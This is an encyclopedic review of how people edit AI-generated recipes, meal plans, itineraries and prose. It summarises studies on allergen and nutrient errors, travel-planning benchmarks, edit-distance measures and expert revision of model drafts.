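# Human editing of machine-generated plans and drafts in creative and household tasks

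## What is compared when a person edits a machine's plan?

People edit machine-generated plans when they take what a generative model has written, such as a recipe, an itinerary or a lesson plan, and correct it, rework it, choose among several versions or throw it away. Translators have long worked this way on machine drafts and call it post-editing. Since chatbots reached ordinary homes, people with no training in the task do it too. Researchers compare the edited version with the raw one to see whether it is better, and how much that depends on who edits it. A plan here is any output that someone or something will carry out, including the list of steps a software agent follows. Stories and advertisements are not plans, but people edit them in much the same way.

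In a hypothetical example, a host asks a model for a dinner menu for six guests, one of whom is allergic to fish. The model proposes Caesar salad with a bottled dressing, roast chicken in herb butter, fried potatoes and a lemon tart, and adds a shopping list and a timetable. Caesar dressing contains anchovies, according to the Institute of Child Nutrition's *Family Child Care Food Allergy Fact Sheets Fish Allergies*, though the menu looks safe because it has no fish course.

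A cook who revises this menu replaces the dressing with lemon, oil and mustard. She also adds a line saying that the potatoes need fresh oil, because oil used to fry cod last week can carry fish into a dish whose recipe has none. Allergy educators use the term cross-contact for the accidental transfer of an allergen to a food or surface that was free of it. The Celiac Disease Foundation's *Can AI Be Trusted for Celiac Disease Education* (2026) describes a test of three models, including Gemini 2.0, in which 13 to 24 per cent of answers contained errors and the models did worse on practical matters such as cross-contact.

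The host, revising the same menu, sees no fish and leaves the salad alone. He knows that his oven is small, so he replaces the tart with bought ice cream, an improvement the cook could not have known to make. He also glazes the chicken with barbecue sauce because his guests like it. Virginia Tech (2021) lists barbecue sauce among the unexpected sources of fish, so the menu may now have two hazards instead of one. The host could have checked the bottles for fish, but he had no reason to. FARE's *Tips for Avoiding Your Allergen* (2025) explains that US rules require manufacturers to name fish and eight other major allergens in plain English on the label.

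The model's mistake is plausible. In *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT*, Niszczota and Rybicka (2023) had the early 2023 version of ChatGPT write 56 diets for imaginary people with food allergies. They found that it was generally accurate but could produce harmful diets. It left the allergen in four of the 56, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nutrition Research*. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* mentions one mistake, the inclusion of almond milk in a nut-free diet.

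### Three versions and a baseline

The menu as the model wrote it is the unaided output, which no person has edited or chosen from among others. The cook's edited version is expert-revised output, because the cook has professional skill in the task. The host's edited version is lay-revised output, because the host is an ordinary user without that skill. The comparison also needs a human-only baseline, the menu a person would have written without a model, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the model contributed anything.

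| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Unaided output and human-only baseline | Could the model stand in for the person? |
| Expert-revised output and unaided output | What does an expert's revision add? |
| Lay-revised output and unaided output | Does an ordinary user make the draft better or worse? |
| Expert-revised output and lay-revised output | How much does skill matter when both people start from the same draft? |
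| Expert-revised output and an expert's human-only baseline | Was the draft worth having? |
| Lay-revised output and a layperson's human-only baseline | Does a user with a draft do better than a similar user alone? |

The baseline and the revision have to come from the same sort of person. If the cook's revision beats a menu that the host wrote alone, the cook's skill alone may explain the difference. Even if the revision is only as good as the baseline, the draft can still be useful because it saves time, for example if the cook needed ten minutes with it and would have needed an hour without it. No single study appears to compare all three versions of one household plan, so the evidence has to come from studies that each cover one or two rows of the table, often with different models and judges.

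### What an editor can do with a draft

Correcting an error means finding something false or unworkable and fixing it, as the cook did with the dressing. Noticing the error is usually the hard part. Refining the style changes how the draft reads but not its content, so warmer prose makes a menu card more pleasant to read but no safer for the guest. In a story or an advertisement, where style is much of the product, refining it may account for the whole improvement.

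Selection means choosing among several outputs without rewriting any of them. The host could ask for five menus and keep the one that starts with tomato soup. That would remove the anchovies, perhaps without his knowing they were there. But selection can do no better than the best output offered, and it depends on the person recognising that output.

An editor can also reject the draft and start again, which researchers easily overlook. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, paid researchers to carry out research ideas, some from people and some from a model. One participant found the assigned idea too vague to execute without inventing the method, so the team ended that project and left it out of the analysis. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a study of editing that did the same would overrate the drafts, because the worst ones would be excluded before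 anyone scored them.

All of these acts start from a finished draft. In co-creation, the person and the model take turns contributing from the start, so there is no separate original draft to compare with the result.

### Measures of quality

In a blind ranking, judges order several versions without knowing who or what produced them. The method suits work where quality is largely a matter of taste, such as literary paragraphs that professional writers have reworked from model drafts, and it stops judges from marking a text down because a machine wrote it. However, a ranking doesn't measure how much better one version is than another or whether any of them is acceptable, so the top-ranked of three menus could still make a guest seriously ill.

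An expert rubric, a checklist that specialists apply to each output, can catch that. *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models apply material supplied with the task, contains a case similar to the allergy dinner. GPT-5.2 had to act as a recipe assistant that never uses dairy or peanuts, keeps hands-on work to 15 minutes and always includes a product from one shop's list. A user asked for a sophisticated oxtail macaroni cheese for Thanksgiving. The model declined to use dairy and gave advice on browning the meat and seasoning the pasta, but it never wrote a dairy-free recipe. The answer passes on allergens but fails the 14-item rubric, because most of the items require parts of a recipe someone could cook from.

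Rubrics have limits too. In *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans*, three dietitians, working blind, used a 25-item checklist to assess 48 one-day diets for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which patients must keep the amino acid phenylalanine within a narrow range. ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 wrote the diets in February 2026. The dietitians' agreement on individual plans was modest, and a separate recalculation of the nutrients was needed to show that 36 of the 48 plans supplied less phenylalanine than the case prescribed.

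The easiest measure is the user's own preference, such as which menu a host would rather cook. For a holiday itinerary this may be close to the right measure, since the user is the one going and has tastes that no outside judge could know. But users cannot mark down a plan for a hazard they have never heard of, and they may favour a version because they worked on it. A personal tone can also mislead them. In *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, diet plans for a hormonal disorder appeared tailored to the patient, but expert reviewers found red flags in plans from every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

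The most direct test of a plan is to carry it out. Somebody cooks the dinner or, if an ordinary user has edited an agent's steps for an errand, checks whether the agent completes it. This takes time and materials and can be unsafe, so researchers often judge the written plan instead.

### Why a plan can read well and fail in use

Judging a plan on paper can give a badly wrong result. In *Evaluating Physically Grounded Procedural Reasoning in VLMs through Real-World Execution*, Wardle (2026) showed photographs of ten simple crochet pieces to four 2026 models (Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and Inkling) and had each write a pattern for every piece. Wardle then crocheted all 40 patterns by hand, which took about 60 hours. Every pattern was fluent, but only four were free of errors, all of them from Gemini 3.7 Flash.

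The pattern for a circle shows how this happens. For a disc to lie flat, each round must add roughly 2π*H*/*W* stitches, where *H* is the height of a stitch and *W* its width, or about six when the two are equal. Kimi K3 and Inkling both produced patterns labelled as flat circles that stopped increasing after the second round, so the fabric curved into a cup. Typically, a model writes a faulty row, ends it with the stitch count that a correct row might have had, and builds the next row on that count. The errors accumulate, but the text stays orderly and doesn't reveal them. Recipes have the same structure, since step five uses the dough that step two was supposed to produce.

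Wardle scored the pieces alone, knew which model had written each pattern, and kept the models' extended reasoning off or low, so four in 40 is not a fair measure of these models at their best. The finding that fluent text can hide a broken procedure does not depend on the exact rate.

Si and colleagues found a similar gap with blind reviewers. Their 43 experts spent an average of 103 hours each turning research ideas into finished projects. The model's ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Before execution, reviewers gave the model's ideas an average overall score of 5.38 out of ten and the human ideas 4.60. After execution, the averages were 3.41 and 3.97, a significantly larger drop for the model's ideas. The difference between the two groups after execution was not significant when each idea counted once, so the study shows that reviewers overrated the model's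 ideas when they had only read them, but does not establish that the human ideas were better. Before execution, reviewers often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work, whereas afterwards they could see the results. An editor who only reads a draft also judges it without seeing how it works in practice.

### Measures of editing effort

Researchers can time an editor or count keystrokes. They can also compute an edit distance, which measures how much the final text differs from the draft. The classic measure, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Translation researchers use the translation edit rate (TER), which counts word-level edits, including moves of whole blocks of words. Its human-targeted variant, HTER, compares the draft with a person's corrected version of it.

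Levenshtein distance handles rearrangement poorly. If the cook swaps two 400-character paragraphs, the distance can reach 800, though she made one cut and one paste. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, propose a measure that treats such a move as cheap. It rests on Lempel-Ziv 77, a compression method that works through a text from left to right and splits it into phrases, each the longest stretch that has already occurred earlier. A repetitive text needs few phrases. With *S* for the draft, *T* for the edited text and LZ for the number of phrases, the distance is

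*d*(*S* → *T*) = LZ(*S* | *T*) − LZ(*S*)

where *S* | *T* is the draft, a separator and the edited text in one string. The result is the number of extra phrases that the edited text requires once the draft is already there. The two swapped paragraphs add about three phrases, one of them for the separator. A new paragraph on cross-contact, which repeats little of the draft, adds many.

To test the measure, Devatine and Abraham had Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, answer 200 French accounting questions without reference material. Four accounting experts each edited all 200 answers with a correct reference text at hand, producing 800 timed edits. The correlation with editing time was 0.71 for compression distance, 0.68 for Levenshtein distance and 0.42 for TER, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation. The researchers then added the reference text to the draft before calculating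 the distances, so that sentences pasted from it no longer counted as new writing. The correlation rose to 0.81 for compression distance and fell to 0.59 for Levenshtein distance.

The advantage depends on how people edit. Five professionals edited an older set of English–Spanish translations in software that did not directly support moving blocks, and there the two measures did about equally well. Both correlated with editing time at between 0.55 and 0.73, depending on the translator. Even a correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variation in editing time unexplained (1 − 0.81² ≈ 0.34). Some of that variation presumably comes from time the expert spent reading, checking and deciding to leave a sentence alone.

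Neither editing time nor edit distance shows whether an edit helped, and Devatine and Abraham did not score the edited answers for quality. A long edit may mean that the draft was poor or the editor was fussy. In the dinner example, the change that protects the guest takes one line, while a host could reword the whole menu and still leave the anchovies in. In one of Wardle's tests, replacing every whole number in a benchmark's human-written crochet patterns with a random one made them unusable as instructions, yet they still scored 82 out of 100 against the originals on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap.

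Two rates measure the outcome of editing. The repair rate is the share of flawed outputs that an editor fixes, and the spoil rate is the share of sound outputs that an editor makes worse. An editor who changes a lot can score high on both.

Studies score quality on different scales, so researchers often convert the results to a standardised effect size such as Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, reduced slightly for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.2 in favour of revision (by convention a small effect) means that the average revised plan scores higher than about 58 per cent of the unrevised ones. A *g* of 0.5 (a medium effect) means that it scores higher than about 69 per cent. If there were no difference between the groups, the figure would be 50 per cent.

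## How good are household plans that nobody has edited?

Editing can help most where the unedited output is weak, so this section looks at how often a model gets a recipe, meal plan or itinerary right on its own. There is little evidence on recipes, because hardly any researchers have cooked the food. Meal plans are easier to check, since anyone with a nutrient database can recalculate the nutrients, and researchers who did so found large errors. The best evidence is on itineraries, because a program can check hundreds of them against fixed rules.

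### Recipes

One comparison did involve real baking. Dan Souza of America's Test Kitchen, a US organisation that develops and tests recipes, asked ChatGPT and a recipe app called DishGen for chocolate chip cookie recipes. The US broadcaster NPR then compared the resulting cookies with ones made from the Test Kitchen's own recipe. According to Michigan Public's *Can AI make better chocolate chip cookie recipes than humans?*, the two programs produced almost the same recipe, close to the one on the back of a packet of Toll House chocolate chips. The tasters found the cookies "pretty good but a little boring", and a ChatGPT variant meant to be chewier came out too chewy. They preferred the Test Kitchen's cookies, which are made with browned butter that adds a nutty flavour and makes them denser.

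This was an informal test of one dish. Souza works for the organisation whose recipe won, and NPR did not report how many people tasted the cookies, which version of ChatGPT wrote the recipe, or whether the tasting was blind. Cookies are also an easy test for ChatGPT, because people have published so many cookie recipes that an average of them is likely to be edible. Souza got a different recipe when he repeated the request on another day, so a second batch might have turned out better or worse.

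Larger studies have asked people to judge recipes without cooking them. Kraus, Bevan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Recipe Blog Is Evaluated Similarly to a Recipe Blog*, surveyed 948 students at Utah State University in late 2023. Each student looked at one of two blogs, one written by students on a food course and the other with recipes written by GPT-4. On a five-point scale, readers gave the student blog 4.13 for ease of preparation and the GPT-4 blog 4.08, and the two groups were about equally likely to say they would cook the recipes at home. The only significant difference was that the student blog scored higher for suiting a small budget (4.14 against 4.02). The researchers attributed this to the dishes they had chosen for the GPT-4 blog, some of which used expensive ingredients such as salmon.

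The researchers edited the introductions on the GPT-4 blog but left the ingredients, amounts and cooking times as the model had produced them, and nobody cooked the recipes for the study. The ratings show how the recipes looked to students reading them on a screen. In *Stirring Up Trouble*, Gilbert quotes Stacy Bevan, one of the researchers, as warning that AI advice on food "can look good to an inexperienced eye".

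In an Oxford study, *Would you trust an AI chef?*, Califano, Zhang and Spence (2024) tested whether labelling a recipe as AI-generated changes how people judge it. They asked 201 people in the UK to imagine hosting a gathering and to judge four recipes found online. Two were standard, for a Negroni cocktail and a lasagne, and two were innovative versions, a white Negroni and a lasagne with tomato jam and bacon. Everyone saw the same recipes, but some participants read that an AI had generated them and the rest that they came from a cookbook. The AI label made no difference to trust in the standard recipes. It lowered trust in the innovative ones, although people expected them to taste just as good and were just as willing to use them.

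Again, nobody cooked or mixed a drink, and nothing indicates that a model wrote any of the four recipes. The study measures the reputation of AI recipes, which may be better or worse than they deserve. Califano and colleagues suggest that readers may assume someone has tested a cookbook recipe, which would matter most for a dish they have never made.

Springer Nature Communities' *Can a machine think like a Chef?* describes a test in New Delhi in which final-year hospitality students read recipes and tried to tell traditional ones from those produced by a text generator named Ratatouille. Its developers said the generator barely passed. They had not yet reported how the dishes taste.

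### The Pak'nSave meal planner

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched the Savey Meal-bot, an app that turned a customer's leftovers into a recipe. It ran on GPT-3.5, according to TRT World's *New Zealand supermarket AI meal planner app suggests poisonous recipes*. Some customers entered household products instead of food, and the app produced recipes for those too. Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe* lists poison bread sandwiches and mosquito-repellent roast potatoes among them.

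In the best-known case, a user named Hehir entered ammonia and bleach and received a recipe for a drink called "aromatic water mix", according to Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023). News reports identified the product as chlorine gas, but ammonia and bleach mainly give off chloramines, which are also toxic. The recipe recommended serving the mixture cold and included no warning about the gas, according to Next Nature's *AI supermarket bot suggests serving human flesh and chlorine gas*.

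This happened because the app accepted any ingredient that a user typed, and the model wrote a recipe around it. Hehir told Newshub that he had expected some protection or warning, though he also thought that only an idiot would make the drink. The company did state in a disclaimer on the website that users had to be over 18, that no human reviewed the recipes and that it did not guarantee they were fit to eat.

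Foodstuffs, which owns Pak'nSave, replied that the app had already generated 35,000 meal ideas and that the company wanted people to have fun with it. A spokesman blamed a small minority for using it inappropriately. The company kept the app online but changed what users could enter, Next Nature reported. The AI Incident Database's entry *Pak 'n' Save*, dated 10 August 2023, lists only potential users as harmed, so it seems nobody made the drink.

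These users were trying to provoke a bad recipe, so the case doesn't show how often the app produced a dangerous one from ordinary leftovers. Nobody reviewed the 35,000 recipes, so that figure doesn't show it either. The error was also very easy to spot, since most adults know not to drink bleach. Anchovies in a bottled salad dressing are less dangerous, but far more people would serve them to a guest by mistake.

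### Meal plans

A day's menu can look appetising and still contain the wrong amount of energy or the wrong balance of nutrients. In January 2025, *Diet Quality and Caloric Accuracy in AI-Generated Diet Plans* reported an average score of 71.8 out of 100 on the Diet Quality Index-International for 30 diets from Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT 4.0. The diets scored about 19.8 out of 20 for variety but only 0.27 out of 10 for balance, which covers the proportions of protein, fat and carbohydrate and of different kinds of fat. Someone reading these menus would see the variety in the list of foods but would have to do a calculation to find the imbalance.

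Several audits have found that chatbots' meal plans provide too little energy. In 2026, *Dietary guidance for pregnant women using DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-4.0* compared nine plans from each model, covering three stages of pregnancy and three levels of physical activity, with the women's estimated energy needs. All nine ChatGPT plans fell short, by about 6 to 26 per cent. The largest shortfall was for a very active woman in early pregnancy, who needed 2,628 kilocalories a day and would have got 1,932. Three of DeepSeek-R1's nine plans came within 5 per cent of the estimated need. *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, also from 2026, tested menus that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini wrote under the conditions of an average user. It also found too little energy, and Gemini's menus lacked vitamins.

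Plans also differ between chatbots. In December 2025, *Guideline Compliance of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Diet Plans After Bariatric Surgery* reported on 360 plans that ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok-3 wrote for the same 40 simulated patients at three points after weight-loss surgery. Grok-3's plans contained less energy and less protein than the other two chatbots' plans at every point.

Chatbots often list nutrient totals beside a menu, and a user might take these as evidence that the plan meets its target. *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* (2026) tested the accuracy of such totals. The researchers described 50 patients and their nutritional goals to four chatbots, then recalculated each plan's totals from government food databases. The table gives the percentage of plans in which the chatbot's stated figure was within 10 per cent of the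 recalculated one.

| Chatbot | Calories | Protein | Phosphorus | Potassium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 42 | 52 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude | 38 | 34 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini | 28 | 50 | 12 | 8 |
| Llama | 12 | 28 | 6 | 20 |

On average, all four chatbots understated potassium and phosphorus. A 10 per cent margin is strict because the composition of food varies, but natural variation would produce errors in both directions. People on haemodialysis have to limit both minerals because their kidneys no longer clear them, and too much potassium can disturb heart rhythm. A patient who trusted the chatbots' totals could exceed the limit every day without knowing it.

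These audits measured energy and nutrients. The most direct count for allergens is still the early 2023 test of ChatGPT, in which about 7 per cent of the diets contained the allergen. Nobody appears to have repeated that count with a 2026 model.

Some researchers have reached more favourable conclusions. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, from 2026, summarises a systematic review of ChatGPT's dietary advice in which most studies reported satisfactory accuracy and a few found it as good as a dietitian's or better. The review also warned about safety and nutrient adequacy. The disagreement may come partly from how the plans were assessed. A reviewer reading a plan can see whether it follows the general principles of a diet, but a plan that does can still miss the numerical targets, as most of the phenylketonuria diets did.

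### Itineraries

A trip has to satisfy many conditions at once, and one broken condition can spoil it. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. An agent, meaning a model that can use software tools, searches a fixed database of about four million records for flights, restaurants, attractions and lodging, and returns a plan. A program checks the plan against up to 13 constraints.

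Eight of the constraints are common sense, and the request does not mention them:

- every place and flight in the plan exists in the database
- nothing essential is missing, such as somewhere to sleep
- each day's activities are in that day's city
- the route between cities is reasonable
- no restaurant appears twice
- no attraction appears twice
- the means of transport do not conflict, as they would if the traveller flew out and drove her own car home
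- the stay at each lodging meets its minimum number of nights

The other five come from the traveller: budget, room type, house rules such as whether pets may stay, cuisine, and any means of transport to avoid.

A plan passes only if it meets every constraint that applies. GPT-4-Turbo, the best model in the original test, passed 0.6 per cent of the time. When Xie and colleagues supplied the relevant information, so that the model only had to plan, it passed 4.4 per cent of the time. These plans met 80.6 per cent of the individual common-sense constraints, but only 15.2 per cent of the plans met them all. The gap is partly due to the number of constraints, since missing any one of them is enough to fail. If a model met each of 13 constraints 90 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, only about a quarter of its plans would meet all 13 (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

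Constraints that depend on the whole trip were the hardest to meet. On the most difficult requests, with the information supplied, 99.1 per cent of GPT-4-Turbo's plans had a reasonable route, but only 30.1 per cent respected the minimum stays and 25.1 per cent kept to the budget. A model can choose a sensible restaurant for Tuesday without considering the rest of the week, but to check that the traveller can afford it, the model has to add up all the other costs.

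All the trips were possible, since twenty graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, taking about 12 minutes each. However, the researchers accepted a student's plan only if it met every constraint, so the benchmark has no human failure rate to compare with the model's.

In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) report the best result since then, having solved 100 per cent of the validation tasks with two 2024 models. Gemini 1.5 Flash planned most of the trips, and Gemini 1.5 Pro planned the few that Flash could not. In their method, the model writes several plans, and a program scores each one and lists the constraints it breaks. The model then criticises the plans, combines the better ones and rewrites them until one passes or it has produced several hundred.

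The high success rate depended on the checking program. Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded on 5.6 per cent of the tasks with a single attempt. The rate rose to 55.6 per cent when the program searched up to 800 separate attempts for one that passed, and to 95.6 per cent when Flash rewrote its plans in response to the program's feedback. No person changed or chose these plans, so they count as unaided output, but the program did much of what an editor would do. A family planning its own holiday has no such program, and somebody would have to write the rules for one.

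Other systems use a model in several rounds of planning. *TriFlow* (2025), which uses GPT-4o and allows up to eight rounds of refinement, passed 91.1 per cent of the validation tasks. On requests with five or more constraints, *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports scores of 36.8 per cent for a system of several cooperating agents and 2.1 per cent for a plain agent. A single request to a chatbot would probably score below the best of these systems. Wizwand's *Planning on TravelPlanner* lists 38.7 per cent for GPT-5-Chat with a direct prompt, though it is a compiled leaderboard and so a weaker source. The set-ups differ, so the figures do not form a single ranking.

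None of the 13 constraints covers travel time between sights, or anything a traveller needs but forgets to mention. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both, using 800 requests that draw on an invented but consistent database of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. A valid plan exists for 533 of the requests. For the other 267, the right answer is to refuse and give the correct reason. GPT-5.6, the best of 15 agents in July 2026, produced a fully valid plan for 46.2 per cent of the solvable requests. The median agent did so for 6.6 per cent, and the worst for none.

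GPT-5.6 handled 97 per cent of the impossible requests correctly. On the solvable ones, it passed most of the checks at least 86.7 per cent of the time, including the check on travel time within a day, which the weakest agent failed in 93.8 per cent of cases. But it met unstated needs in only 46.3 per cent of the requests that had any. Qi and colleagues define 13 types of traveller, such as disabled people or people with children, and give each type a fixed list of facilities that the plan should include. The lists are crude, since a real elderly traveller might want none of the facilities listed for her type. Still, the results show that even a strong model often fails to infer what a type of traveller is likely to need. A person planning alongside the model could mention such needs as they came up.

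A plan can also meet every need on a list and still be miserable to follow. In *Trip+*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a traveller's profile and had them plan trips to the minute. Another language model then simulated how the traveller would experience the trips. The itineraries tended to be feasible but exhausting, and to depart sharply from the traveller's preferences. No real person took these trips, so the fatigue is a model's estimate.

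### Four kinds of failure

The failures in these recipes, diets and trips fall into four kinds. Some are obvious to anyone who reads the plan, while others become apparent only when someone looks up a fact, does a calculation or carries out the plan.

| Failure | Examples | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Bleach in a drink; too much potassium for a dialysis patient | Bleach shows on the page; potassium shows only in a calculation |
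| Impossible to carry out | A hotel that does not exist; two sights too far apart for one day | On the page, if the reader looks them up; otherwise on the trip |
| Ignores a stated constraint | Meat in a vegetarian dish; a trip over budget | On the page, sometimes after some arithmetic |
| Merely dull | A bland cookie; an unimaginative itinerary | Usually at the table or on the trip |

Ignored constraints are the easiest errors to catch, because the reader can compare the plan with the request. One student in the Utah State survey remembered a supposedly vegetarian AI recipe that included chicken stock. Numerical errors are harder to notice. Someone has to add up every fare, room and meal to check whether an itinerary stays within budget, and a diet that misses its calorie target looks much like one that meets it.

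Readers can spot some impossible steps in a plan, but others become apparent only when someone tries to carry them out. In one failure that Xie and colleagues describe, an agent gave the same flight number for the outward and return journeys, which a careful reader could notice. An invented hotel looks real until somebody tries to book it. In a recipe, the proportions may be wrong, and a cook who has never made the dish may learn that the dough is too wet only when it sticks to her hands.

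Safety depends more on what the reader knows. A few hazards don't show up in use either, at least not soon. The dialysis patient's dinner tastes normal, and a pregnant woman who eats 700 kilocalories too few may blame her hunger on the pregnancy. Trying a plan out is a good way to catch a bad cookie recipe, but it won't reliably reveal these errors before they do harm.

People usually notice that a plan is dull only when they eat the food or take the trip, though experience helps. Souza judged from the ingredients that the machine's cookie recipe was average, but most people would have had to bake it to tell. Exhausting itineraries are also hard to spot in advance, because a day with six sights can look good on paper and be tiring by mid-afternoon. Missing the unstated needs in *TREK* could count as more than one kind of failure. A hotel without a lift may prevent a guest in a wheelchair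 from reaching the room but only annoy another guest.

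## What changes when an expert revises the output?

A specialist would spot many of the failures described above. A dietitian routinely checks potassium, and a professional cook may see from the proportions that a dough will be too wet. But very few researchers have asked such people to correct machine-made plans and then measured the result. The controlled evidence on expert revision comes mainly from studies of prose, in which writers, editors and translators reworked machine drafts and judges compared the versions.

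### Writers editing model prose

The most detailed record of expert revision is LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), a collection of 1,057 paragraphs written by models and edited by professional writers. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) describe it in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* They started with published paragraphs, mostly fiction from the New Yorker, with some food, travel and advice writing, and used GPT-4o to turn each one into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all models from 2024, each responded to about a third of the instructions, with a prompt to avoid clichés and ornamental language. Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing then made 8,035 edits to the results, about eight for every 200 words.

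The list of faults also came from writers. In a first round, eight writers, three of whom later joined the group of eighteen, edited 200 paragraphs and labelled each problem in their own words. The researchers merged their 50 labels into seven categories, which the eighteen used for the full collection.

| Fault | What the writers objected to | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Misused or inelegant words, unclear pronouns | 28% |
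| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences, missing transitions | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | Spelling out what a reader could infer | 18% |
| Cliché | Images and phrases worn out by use | 17% |
| Purple prose | Ornate language that conveys little | About 17% with the next two |
| Lack of specificity and detail | Generalities where a scene needs particulars | |
| Tense inconsistency | Drifting between past and present | |

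The three models had similar faults in similar proportions, and the writers saw no significant difference in quality between them. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15 per cent of the machine-generated paragraphs.

About 74 per cent of the edits replaced one wording with another, 18 per cent deleted text and 8 per cent inserted it. An edit counted as a deletion or an insertion if it changed the length by at least 40 characters, or if it only removed or only added text. In one example, a model had written "Janet lay in bed each night, her mind a whirlpool of restless thoughts". A writer marked the cliché and changed the sentence to "Each night, Janet lay prone in her bed and unable to sleep".

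A model that edited the same sentence produced "Janet lay in bed each night, unable to sleep", arguably the cleaner of the two. Models did worse when a passage needed something new. In another paragraph, a woman's irritation at a noise turns to calm. The writer explained the calm by adding that the noise meant somebody else was awake too. The model added that the thumping was hypnotic and put her in a trance, which is more of the same kind of prose.

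Experts don't all make the same edits. When three writers worked separately on the same 50 paragraphs, one made an average of 9.4 edits and the others made about six. They agreed moderately on where a paragraph went wrong, since roughly 57 per cent of the text that one writer marked was also marked by another. They agreed much less on what was wrong with it, and the figure fell to 23 per cent when the two also had to give the same reason.

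To test whether the edits helped, Chakrabarty and colleagues had judges rank three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the unedited one, the writer's edit and an edit by the model that had written the paragraph. Three judges ranked each set without knowing how the versions differed. They put the writer's edit first 65 per cent of the time and the unedited paragraph last 60 per cent of the time. How often each version beat a rival can be calculated from its average rank, *r*. On average, *r* − 1 of its two rivals rank above it, so it wins (3 − *r*)/2 of its pairings.

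| Version | Average rank (1 is best) | Share of pairings won |
|---|---|---|
| Writer-edited | 1.50 | 75% |
| Model-edited | 1.99 | About 50% |
| Unedited | 2.51 | About 25% |

This is good evidence that experts think expert revision improves model prose. It is weaker evidence about other readers, because the judges were 12 of the same 18 writers. None ranked a paragraph they had edited or seen before, but they had similar training and had spent weeks looking for the same seven faults, so they were likely to prefer text without them. Even so, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.505 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The ranking also included no paragraphs written entirely by humans, although the researchers had the published originals, so it cannot show whether an edited paragraph is as good as one that a writer composed from scratch.

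For half of the paragraphs, the model rewrote passages that a human writer had marked as faulty. For the other half, it had to find the faults itself. The edited paragraphs had the same average rank, 1.99, in both cases. This suggests that even when a model is told exactly which phrase is dull, it can't replace it as well as a writer can. A hidden allergen, by contrast, is usually harder to notice than to fix, since changing the dressing is enough.

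### Models trained on the edits

If experts' edits follow a pattern, a model might learn to make them. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used LAMP to train two kinds of model. One lists the weak phrases in a draft and rewrites them. The other scores a paragraph from 1 to 10, and was trained on the scores that the writers gave each paragraph before and after editing.

The researchers then combined the editing model with the scoring model. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. For each draft, the editing model produced 20 revisions, and the scoring model discarded those it rated below the draft. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random surviving revision and the top-scoring one. The average ranks were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random revision and 1.58 for the top-scoring revision.

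Training on experts' edits did little by itself. A typical revision was only slightly better than the draft, even after the scoring model had removed the lowest-scoring ones. Most of the gain came from using that model, which was trained on experts' judgement, to select among versions. The model was fallible, though. An individual writer agreed with its choice 55 per cent of the time when two versions had nearly the same score, and 80 per cent when the scores differed by more than three points.

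An ordinary model would have been a poor substitute for the trained scorer. On a benchmark of paired texts, GPT-4o picked the one people preferred only 40.9 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance, while the trained scorer reached 74.3 per cent. OpenAI's later o3 model reached 64.3 per cent. GPT-4o did worst, at 7.5 per cent, on a set that paired human writing with machine versions, because it nearly always chose the machine version. Someone who asks a chatbot whether its own draft needs work may therefore get a biased answer, although nobody has reported this test for the models of 2026.

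The nine writers saw no human-edited version, so their ranking can't show how close the method came to expert editing. Chakrabarty and colleagues say the result is nowhere near expert writing. Other training methods may do better. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that readers sometimes prefer fiction from a specially trained model to expert human writing, at least in short excerpts.

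### How much of a draft experts keep

LAMP's writers fixed occasional phrases, but editors with more freedom change far more. *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 2,187 expert-edited texts. Ten open models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, had answered questions, summarised or rewritten documents, and produced pieces such as poems. Twenty-five editors, overseen by two lead editors, then checked facts where necessary, corrected errors and improved the style.

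The guidelines recommended changing 20 to 40 per cent of each text, but the editors changed 70 per cent on average. Several said the range was hard to keep to because rewriting a whole section could work better than fixing parts of it. They also said the core content usually survived. This suggests that experts often keep what a draft says while replacing most of its wording. However, a program that compares text strings can overstate the change when a sentence has only moved.

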